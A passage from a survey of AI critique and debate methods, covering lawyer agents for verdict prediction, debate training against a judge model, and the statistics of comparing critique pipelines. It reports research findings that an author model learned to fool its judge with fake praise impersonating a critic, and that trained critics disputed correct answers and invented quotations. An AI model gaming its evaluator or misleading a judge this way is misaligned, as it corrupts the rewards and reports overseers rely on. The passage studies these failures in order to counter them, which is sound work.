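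Disagreement is more useful because it shows which answers are less reliable. When mid-sized models voted unanimously, they were right about 70% of the time, but split votes were right only 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. A system could send the split votes, about a quarter of the cases, to a person, but it can't identify them if it forces the models to agree.

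Agents can also be influenced by who wrote an answer. The usual debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the rest as other agents', so the agent can defer to its peers or stick to its own answer regardless of the arguments. In separate work on identity bias, Choi and colleagues (2025) removed these labels, which in one case nearly eliminated the effect. Removing names and shuffling the order is a sensible default because it requires no extra model calls. It can't correct an error that all the agents share, and a distinctive writing style may still reveal the source.

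### Giving the critic a side to argue

Giving the critic a position to defend is one way to prevent easy agreement. Jeong and Lee (2026) did this for criminal cases in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. Models that predict verdicts tend to find people guilty because court records describe the facts from the prosecution's point of view.

The same model plays both a judge and a defence lawyer. The judge considers in turn whether the act was an offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the person can be held responsible. At each step the judge reaches a view, the lawyer writes the best defence the facts allow, and the judge decides again. An acquittal at any step ends the case.

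The ablation below separates the effect of the lawyer's role from the effect of adding a second agent. It uses Qwen2.5-7B and a set of Chinese cases with innocent versions written by a model. The last column is the simple average of the two error rates.

| Version | Innocent people found guilty | Guilty people acquitted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 38.8% | 2.0% | 20.4% |
| Judge with a general critic | 56.4% | 2.0% | 29.2% |
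| Judge with a defence lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.4% |

A general critic, asked only to check the reasoning, led to more wrongful convictions than using no critic. The lawyer led to fewer, so the improvement came from the assigned role rather than the extra agent. But the lawyer also raised wrongful acquittals from 2.0% to 21.6%, and the average error was slightly higher than with the judge alone. Jeong and Lee accept this tradeoff because they consider a false conviction worse than a false acquittal.

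On 3,412 real South Korean judgments, the lawyer version convicted 16.7% of the innocent and acquitted 31.3% of the guilty. A debate without assigned sides convicted 43.0% of the innocent and acquitted 5.3% of the guilty. The two error rates averaged 24% in both versions. Much like using a stricter critic, assigning sides reduced one kind of error and increased the other without lowering the average.

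The strength of the role therefore has to suit the model that receives the argument. When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to a model that other researchers had already trained to recognise innocence, the model acquitted 99.6% of the guilty.

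## Rewarding a critic for exposing the author's errors

The defence lawyer in Jeong and Lee's system argues to change one verdict, whereas in debate training the verdict is also the reward. An author writes an answer, a critic argues against it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning then trains the author to write answers that survive criticism and the critic to write critiques that win. The critique is meant to help the judge give an accurate reward, and is not used to rewrite the answer.

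The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In their game, two models take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would let a judge recognise a right answer without being able to find it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. In their small experiment, two models competed to convince an image classifier by revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

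A later experiment with language models, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used questions about a short story, and the judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. In most AI feedback, the judge can read the whole text it scores, such as a letter.

### One model in both roles

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested the method in a setting where the judge sees the full answer. The study trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it, much as a new model would overtake the older one a developer uses to grade it.

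The same model plays author and critic, with a different prompt for each role:

1. The author thinks in private and writes a visible solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, thinks in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the visible text and votes eight separate times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The author's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the author, the author earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

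The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

| Version | What decides the reward | Model calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Author alone (ordinary RLAIF) | eight votes on the solution | 9 |
| Critique | eight votes on the solution and critique | 10 |
| Critique and rebuttal | eight votes on the solution, critique and author's reply | 11 |
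| True labels | a program that checks the final answer | 1 |

For each problem, the system picks one turn at random to train. If it picks the critique, it produces one solution and several different critiques of it, then compares how well each critique did with the judge. In the two-turn version, about half of the training therefore goes to the author. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, also had to be four times lower to keep the two roles stable. For both reasons, debate took longer to reach its best accuracy. After training, the developer keeps only the author's first answer, so a user's request needs one call.

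### The size of the gain

At its best point in training, the author solved 72.6% of the held-out problems when it trained alone, 74.7% when it trained against a critic and 77.3% when it trained on true labels. The last figure is a rough ceiling for what a judge's votes could achieve. Debate recovered this share of the distance to it:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

The 45% is less certain than it looks because it relies on only one run with true labels, along with three runs without a critic and four with one. If the true-label peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its reported interval, the same calculation would give 66%. The paper also reports a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

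### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

With a critic, the author's accuracy levelled off and stayed there, whereas without one it peaked and then fell while the author's reward kept rising. This result is more useful than the gain of two percentage points, which alone would be a small improvement for a harder training method.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let a be the number of right answers the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it accepts, c the right answers it rejects and d the wrong answers it rejects:

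MCC = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Suppose an author answers 100 problems and gets 70 right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Later, the author still gets 70 right but writes more persuasively, and the judge accepts 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. In this invented example, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96 while the judge gets worse, with its MCC falling from 0.61 to 0.20.

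A developer with true labels could stop training at peak accuracy, but could also train on the labels directly and skip the judge. In tasks that need AI feedback, nobody can tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays accurate for a long time is more useful than one with a slightly higher best score.

Tricks that fool the judge also spread easily from one problem to another. Rewards from the judge carried over from the training problems to new ones better than rewards from true labels did. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth, the author trained alone gained reward faster on the training problems but was less accurate on new ones. Their explanation is that a judge's weak spots are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour everywhere.

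### What the author and critic learned

The author trained alone learned to insert comments praising its own work, written as if they came from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete and in nearly all cases at 60%. The judge's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile of nine, and the problem asks in how many orders the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The author answered 128, having assumed that the ninth letter arrives before any other is typed after lunch. The right answer is 704, because that letter might arrive later or might already be finished. The author's solution included an imaginary critic who found no flaws, and the judge accepted the solution.

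With a real critic, these impersonations did not develop. The author still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the author had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these quibbles only occasionally won a vote or two and seldom a majority.

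The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic received more reward whenever the judge voted against the author, so it had an incentive to dispute them. By late training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and a second prompt that asked only for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour. Training an honest critic therefore requires building honesty into the reward, because the prompt's effect fades during training.

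The reward also overrode a worse prompt, which in a separate run told the author to hide a mistake and give a wrong final answer. The author complied at first, and sometimes gave itself away by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test, since a prompt is easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training.

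### How a critic wins by length

The experiment worked only after the researchers limited the critic. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy collapsed in these runs. When the judge always sides with the critic, every solution gets a reward near zero, so the author can't learn which solutions are better.

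The remedy was to limit critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and a penalty grew with the number of words over it. The limit did not apply to the author's solution or to anyone's private reasoning. Training was stable under all three limits, with similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated.

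A critic can explain a real flaw within a short word limit. In one printed debate, the author claimed that an expression had a certain minimum value. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that no valid numbers produce that value, and the judge ruled against the author. An error that takes a page to explain would not fit. Kenton and colleagues accept this limitation and believe that debate training with current models will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge, unless something restricts the critic.

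Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the author's first answer improves. That is reasonable if the developer discards the critic after training, but this critic would be a poor choice for the pipelines in earlier sections, where a reviser acts on the complaints. A reviser that believed the critic's invented flaws would make a tenant's letter worse.

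### Weaker judges and the value of a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could seldom solve a problem itself. The weakened judge's accuracy fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critique and most slowly with a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the author's accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the ordinary judge and a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal had brought no benefit with the ordinary judge.

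The debates were less encouraging than the scores. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. The author's rebuttal used capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal than when it saw only the critique.

Some simpler alternatives failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions, as Constitutional AI does for its labels, led to faster reward hacking than the single-solution baseline. Making the author write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, keeping the critic fixed or allowing draws worked about as well as having no critic, or worse.

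Another experiment tested what limits the critic. The critic learned to judge solutions reasonably well when rewarded simply for correct judgments, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore identify a wrong answer without being able to get the judge to agree, perhaps because the judge's votes are noisy or seldom change.

### When the critic fools the judge

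Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made the judge worse. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as author and critic on competition mathematics, mainly with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as judge. The author's accuracy rose, and with the small judge its final accuracy was between those reached by training without a critic and by training on true labels.

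Meanwhile the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longest version, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. It learned to say in its first turn that the solution looked correct, then to attack it in strong language in its second. The same pattern appeared more slowly with a judge as capable as the author. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it does.

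Kenton and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the starting point. The model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions well, and the team limited its answers to 768 tokens. Turn order and word limits are equally plausible explanations. In the DeepMind version with a rebuttal, the author spoke last. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

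An author can improve even while its judge gets worse, because reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem. If a harsh judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, right solutions still earn more reward on average. An author that fools the judge is rewarded for wrong answers and learns to produce more of them. The harm is different when a critic gets the judge to reject right answers, which mostly slows the author's learning until the judge rejects nearly everything.

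### Testing the idea without training

Training runs are expensive, so two teams looked for cheaper evidence. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by selecting among sampled outputs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost roughly $500. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers imitated a better author by picking the highest-scoring solution from a random handful, and a better critic by picking the critique that lowered the solution's score most.

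Without a critic, picking solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs in Lean, but raised it by about 20 points on ARC-AGI visual puzzles. Adding a critic undid the losses on programs and proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the author as many extra thinking tokens as the debate used led to lower accuracy than the debate on programs and puzzles, but higher accuracy on proofs.

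In the Arcadia experiment, selecting better critiques made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding that the critic has to train alongside the author, but both results may be right. Picking the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on the judge than thousands of training steps, during which an author could learn what a fixed critic overlooks. The Arcadia experiment also covered only 28 problems, and its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Its debaters had no private reasoning, unlike DeepMind's.

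In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when a critique makes a judge's verdict more accurate. Their critic was free to agree or disagree with the answer. In the baseline, the author argued for its own answer with no critic. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the answer itself when its verdict was correct.

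| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from a critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
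| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge tended to summarise the critique without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to measure before a training run.

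Where the critic helped, the judge wrongly accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer incorrect answers. Accepting such answers during training rewards the author for giving them. Rebuttals brought no further improvement, and the verdicts with and without them agreed 94% to 99% of the time. Rebuttals may matter more once training has taught the critic to bluff, which would fit the DeepMind result with the weakened judge.

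A weak model may be bad at using arguments to correct its judgments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports this with experiments that account for what each judge believed before the debate, so debate doesn't get credit for answers a judge already knew.

### From mathematics to written clauses

Kenton and colleagues could see the judge's votes drift away from the truth because a mathematics problem has one right answer. A clause such as "be polite to everyone" gives no right answer to compare the votes with, so if the reward rose during training on clauses, a developer couldn't tell whether the letters had improved or the author had learned to please the judge.

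The method might work better for some clauses than it does in mathematics. A critic can quote the condescending last line of the landlord letter, or the deadline that cites no source, and the judge can see the problem at once. In the mathematics debates, the judge had to rule on the final answer, which could be right despite a bad step, so it often had to solve the problem itself.

Clauses that need interpretation are riskier. A critic rewarded only for votes against the author gains nothing by admitting that the corrected landlord letter is fine. It would probably object to the mention of small claims court, as the mistaken critic did in the earlier dialogue. If the judge accepts the objection, the author learns to leave small claims court out of every letter. Adding a clause about following the user's request would let the critic attack overly cautious letters too, but no study here shows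 whether the two pressures would balance.

The closest evidence comes from *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a critic and an author together on open-ended tasks, where an answer has to satisfy so many criteria that checking them all takes too many resources. The paper reports more factually accurate text and more correct programs than when every criterion was checked, and critics that kept training worked better than fixed ones. This supports DeepMind over Arcadia on the value of training the critic. But facts and programs can be checked, and the results may not hold for qualities like tone or fairness.

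For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a much stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weak judge. It would miss any mistake both judges make, such as believing in the ten-day federal deadline, so people would still need to read a sample of the letters.

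## Testing which version works better

The results so far depend heavily on the task and the model. Claude beat the outside critics on code but lost to them on tutorials, and debate helped some models with legal questions and hurt others. A developer whose system writes letters for tenants therefore has to compare the versions on their own requests instead of relying on published results. Small mistakes in the design of that comparison can produce a winner that isn't better.

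### Choose the outcome

The right measure depends on how the critique is used. If a person reads it, the developer should count the real flaws it identifies and the false complaints it makes. If the system sends out the revised letter, the developer should judge the revision. If the feedback becomes training data, the developer should train a model on each version's output and judge each model's answers to new requests.

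A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Tang and colleagues, who built the RealCritic benchmark, asked people to rate critiques from an older benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict on the answer is right. The verdict was right for 81.3% of the critiques, but people rated almost a third of those as low quality. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) similarly reports that, among agents solving mathematics problems, a reviewer's precision did not guarantee that the other agents used its critiques.

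### Fix the budget and add the missing controls

Each version should get the same number of calls. The table gives seven ways to spend seven calls on one letter.

| Version | How it spends seven calls | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New drafts | six drafts, one call to pick the best | whether trying again is enough |
| Direct revision | draft, five separate rewrites, one call to pick | whether a written critique adds anything |
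| Self-critique | draft, four fresh-context critiques, merge, revision | the author model as critic |
| Cross-model critique | draft, four critiques by another model, merge, revision | a different critic |
| Mixed critics | draft, two critiques by each model, merge, revision | a mixture of critics |
| Critic-author dialogue | draft, three rounds of critique and revision | replies from the author |
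| Debate | two agents for three rounds, one call to pick | agents reading one another |

Published comparisons often leave out the first two rows. The mixed critics also need to beat four critiques by the stronger of the two models. The model that picks a draft should not also score the experiment, because the versions with a picking step would then be selecting drafts that this model tends to score highly.

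Debate's measured advantage can depend on what it is compared with. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 models, with three agents debating for three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on common-sense questions. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a majority vote over nine independent answers, which takes the same number of calls. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate and isolated revision both clearly beat a single answer, but on a hard set of MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% with isolated revision and 60.7% with debate.

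Two versions that make the same number of calls can still use different numbers of tokens, because debaters read so much of one another's text, so a developer should report both. Labels such as "up to three attempts" can hide larger differences. In one comparison in *Precise but Uncoupled*, a solver working alone and a team of planner, executor and reviewer both had up to three attempts. But the team went through two rounds per attempt, so if each role takes one call per round, the team could use 18 calls and the solver only three.

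Every version should also start from the best first draft it can get. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* includes a checklist for such experiments, which requires strong prompts for the first answer. By this standard, the revision test in Constitutional AI was unfair, because the model wasn't told to be harmless when it wrote the draft. In the tenant's case, every version's drafting prompt should include the four principles. The checklist also forbids giving the system the correct answers, and requires anyone who reports that self-correction fails to have used strong critique prompts.

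### Choose a judge and check it against people

A judge from a different model family than the author and the critics is less likely to share their mistakes. It should see the letters without labels, in random order. People then need to score a sample of the same letters. The sample should come from the close comparisons the developer cares about, because the judge in the Reflect-Reasoning tests agreed with people well on easy pairs but poorly on close ones.

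A judge's random mistakes usually make a real gain look smaller than it is. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good letters and 20% of bad ones. If the share of good letters rises from 60% to 66%, the share that passes rises from 62.0% to 66.2%, so a gain of 6 points looks like 4.2.

A judge that makes different mistakes on different versions can produce a false gain. If the share of bad letters it passes rises to 25% after revision because they sound more careful, the overall pass rate rises by 2 points even when no letter has improved. People have to check letters from each version separately to catch this.

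### Count the answers fixed and broken

An overall score hides the damage that revision does, so the developer should also calculate two rates:

- fixed rate = wrong answers that became right ÷ answers that were wrong at first
- broken rate = right answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were right at first

For letters, "right" can mean that the letter breaks none of the principles.

In a hypothetical test of 200 answers, 120 are right at first. Revision fixes 24 and breaks 12, so 132 are right afterwards and accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. The fixed rate is 24 of the 80 wrong answers, or 30%, and the broken rate is 12 of the 120 right answers, or 10%.

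These rates help predict what would happen on other drafts. If p is the share of answers that were right at first, then:

gain = (1 − p) × fixed rate − p × broken rate

If revision fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 10% of right ones, it leaves accuracy unchanged when 75% of drafts are right. When 90% are right, the same rates lower accuracy by 6 points. A test set with a larger share of wrong drafts than real use will therefore make a reviser look better than it would in use.

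Many papers divide by all answers instead, which would give 12% fixed and 6% broken in this example. The gain in accuracy is the share fixed minus the share broken, so a reader can calculate any one of these figures from the other two. In RealCritic, o1-mini's self-critique fixed about 25.9% of all its answers on a set of science questions, and accuracy rose by 19.4 points, so it must have broken about 6.5%.

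### Work out the margin of error

The 200 answers before and after revision are pairs, and only the pairs that changed carry information about the difference. With b answers fixed, c broken and n in total, the standard error of the gain is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

The standard error here is √(36 − 144/200) ÷ 200, or 2.97 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times this on either side of the 6-point gain, from 0.2 to 11.8 points, so it barely excludes zero. Treating 60% and 66% as results from two unrelated samples would widen the margin from 5.8 to 9.4 points, which is why every version should answer the same requests.

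An exact test gives a less favourable result. If revision were equally likely to fix or break an answer, a split of the 36 changes at least as uneven as 24 to 12 would happen 6.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Two reasonable methods therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the result is too weak to settle the choice.

The test was also too small. If the true gain is 6 points with these rates, a sample of 200 answers has only about an even chance of giving an interval that excludes zero. About 385 answers would raise that chance to 80%.

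The formula can also compare two versions with each other, where b counts the requests that only the first version got right and c counts those that only the second got right. This direct comparison is necessary even when one version clearly beats the draft and the other doesn't, because the difference between the two versions may still be due to chance.

### A result that disappeared

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated runs of the same case are not. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four versions of a code-review system on eight programs with planted defects. Each version reviewed each program three times, for 24 runs per version.

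| Version | Runs that found the planted defect |
|---|---|
| Two models review the code once | 14 of 24 |
| Each model also revises its list after seeing the other's | 18 of 24 |
| Each model also revises its list without seeing the other's | 22 of 24 |
| An existing review tool, octo | 9 of 24 |

If the 24 runs were independent, two of the differences would look significant, 22 against 14 (p = 0.017) and 18 against 9 (p = 0.019). But in 21 of the 32 combinations of program and version, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it, so repeating a run added little information.

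Kwon therefore repeated the tests with each program as one unit. In the comparison of 22 with 14, the two versions differed on only five programs, and the version with the second pass did better on all five. If neither version were better, each of those programs would be like a coin toss, and the probability of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. The p-value for the other comparison rose to 0.109. Even without the change of unit, correcting for the study's four comparisons would have left neither result significant, since it raises both original p-values to 0.068.

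Results varied as much between runs as between versions. The two versions with a second pass had identical stored prompts for the first pass, yet they found 15 and 20 defects in it. The second pass added three and two respectively, all in the same program, and lost none. So of the eight-run gap between 22 and 14, six were already there before the step Kwon wanted to test.

Kwon had already replaced an earlier scoring method that counted complaints in empty reviews. To check the new scorer, Kwon altered 12 true complaints to make them false and mixed them with 12 unaltered ones. The scorer rejected all the false complaints and kept 11 of the true ones, leaving the last undecided. The main result disappeared because of a later correction for repeated runs, not because of the new scorer.

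With eight programs, the test could detect only a very large effect, so a second pass may still be useful. Kwon estimates that the next test needs 12 to 25 programs, and running the same eight more times would not make up for having too few.

The same problem would affect the invented test if its 200 answers were four drafts for each of 50 requests. With m drafts per request and a correlation of r between their results, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). If r is 0.5, the margin rises from 5.8 points to 9.2, and the confidence interval around the 6-point gain includes zero. The simplest fix is to average the results for each request and treat the 50 averages as the sample. In tests of trained models, each training run counts as one observation, so 1,000 answers from one trained model don't show how much a second run would differ.

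### Planted errors, matchers and length

Testers know where planted errors are, but these errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Kwon first checked the scorer with invented complaints at three levels of difficulty, and it rejected them all. This showed only that the scorer could spot easy fakes, so Kwon built the harder set from true complaints. A developer could likewise mix planted flaws with flaws that people have found in real letters.

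Testing also requires deciding whether a complaint refers to the planted flaw. A checker that compares words, like Song's, can accept an unrelated complaint that shares a word. Kwon tested each program's keywords against the other seven programs and got four false matches out of 56. Kwon also rewrote the keywords using only the differences between the faulty files and their clean copies, so that they could not be fitted to the reviews, and none of the 72 verdicts changed. One program had no clean copy, so its keywords remained unconfirmed.

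A model can do the matching instead. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which tests systems that look for unstated limitations in scientific papers, uses a judge model to decide whether a complaint and a known limitation concern the same weakness. The judge can match the two even when their wording differs, but it may also accept pairs that don't match. The developer can test it on pairs that people have labelled, including complaints about the right sentence that give the wrong reason.

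Long reviews have an advantage with either kind of matcher, because each extra complaint is another chance of a match. In Kwon's test, the four versions made 94, 128, 178 and 192 complaints, and the versions that made more complaints found more defects. Length was not the only factor, since one set of first-pass reviews found 20 defects with 136 complaints and another found 15 with 146. It is fairer to give each critic the same maximum number of complaints, or to measure recall on only its first five. For revised letters, the developer can repeat the comparison on pairs of similar length.

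A test also needs a rule for missing output. The octo tool returned nothing in 7 of its 24 runs. Its score is 9 of 24 if those runs count as failures and 9 of 17 if they are left out. The first figure is for someone who depends on the tool, and the second measures only the reviews it wrote. Both are useful as long as the report labels them.

### Comparisons of several versions at equal cost

No published study seems to compare self-critique, cross-model critique, critic-author dialogue and debate in one design at equal cost, on written clauses or any other task. A few studies cover part of this comparison.

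*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares a majority vote over independent answers, repeated revision by one model, and debate, with up to 16 generations per problem for each method. The debate results in the table are for eight agents and two rounds. AIME here means the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | MATH500: vote | MATH500: self-revision | MATH500: debate | AIME: vote | AIME: self-revision | AIME: debate |
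|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 46.4% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 71.5% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 76.8% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 75.1% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

Voting did best on MATH500 for all four models, and self-revision always came last. The paper concludes that debate helps small models on very hard problems, but although the smallest model's score on AIME doubled, the gain was only 1.3 problems out of 60. Debates between different models tended to score below the best model in the group.

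The safety results were different. Qwen2.5-3B complied with more harmful requests after repeated self-revision, and also after debate with copies of itself, though the increase was smaller. When the debaters were different models, the group usually became about as safe as its safest member. The prompts contained no safety instructions, so the results may not apply to a critic that is given clauses to apply.

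*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well pairs of models detect errors in GPT-4's answers from the ReaLMistake benchmark. In competitive debate, each model defends an assigned verdict. In consensus debate, the models try to agree. In the paper's collaborative version, the models add missing evidence and accept each other's correct points, and a judge decides.

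The scores are F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, averaged over ten runs.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Collaborative | Consensus | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Collaborative debate also beat repeated samples from one model using the same number of tokens, and it beat votes from both models, which levelled off at about 82. Every form of debate between two copies of GPT-4o mini scored below one copy working alone.

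The measure is a serious problem, though, because about 62% of the GPT-4 answers contained an error. A critic that called every answer wrong would have perfect recall and 62% precision. Its F2 would be 89.2, higher than any method's score in the table. Its F1 would be 76.8, which collaborative debate beat with only one of six pairs of models in the paper's single-run results. The rankings may therefore partly reflect how readily each method reports errors, and they could change on drafts that are mostly good.

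Two other comparisons are less complete. *WISE* (2025) compares self-reflection, repeated sampling, feedback from the same model and debate between models on problems with images, giving each method roughly 30 calls. Its own method, a weighted form of debate, performs best. Asad and colleagues gave self-critique extra revisions on harmful prompts until it produced as many tokens as debate, and debate was still safer. That is hard to reconcile with their HarmBench results, where self-critique with clauses beat every form of debate that lacked stored lessons.

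The missing experiment would not be expensive. Running the seven versions above on 385 tenant requests would take 18,865 calls before judging. In its simulation of debate training, the Arcadia team made a little under three times as many calls on each problem, at roughly $500 per problem.
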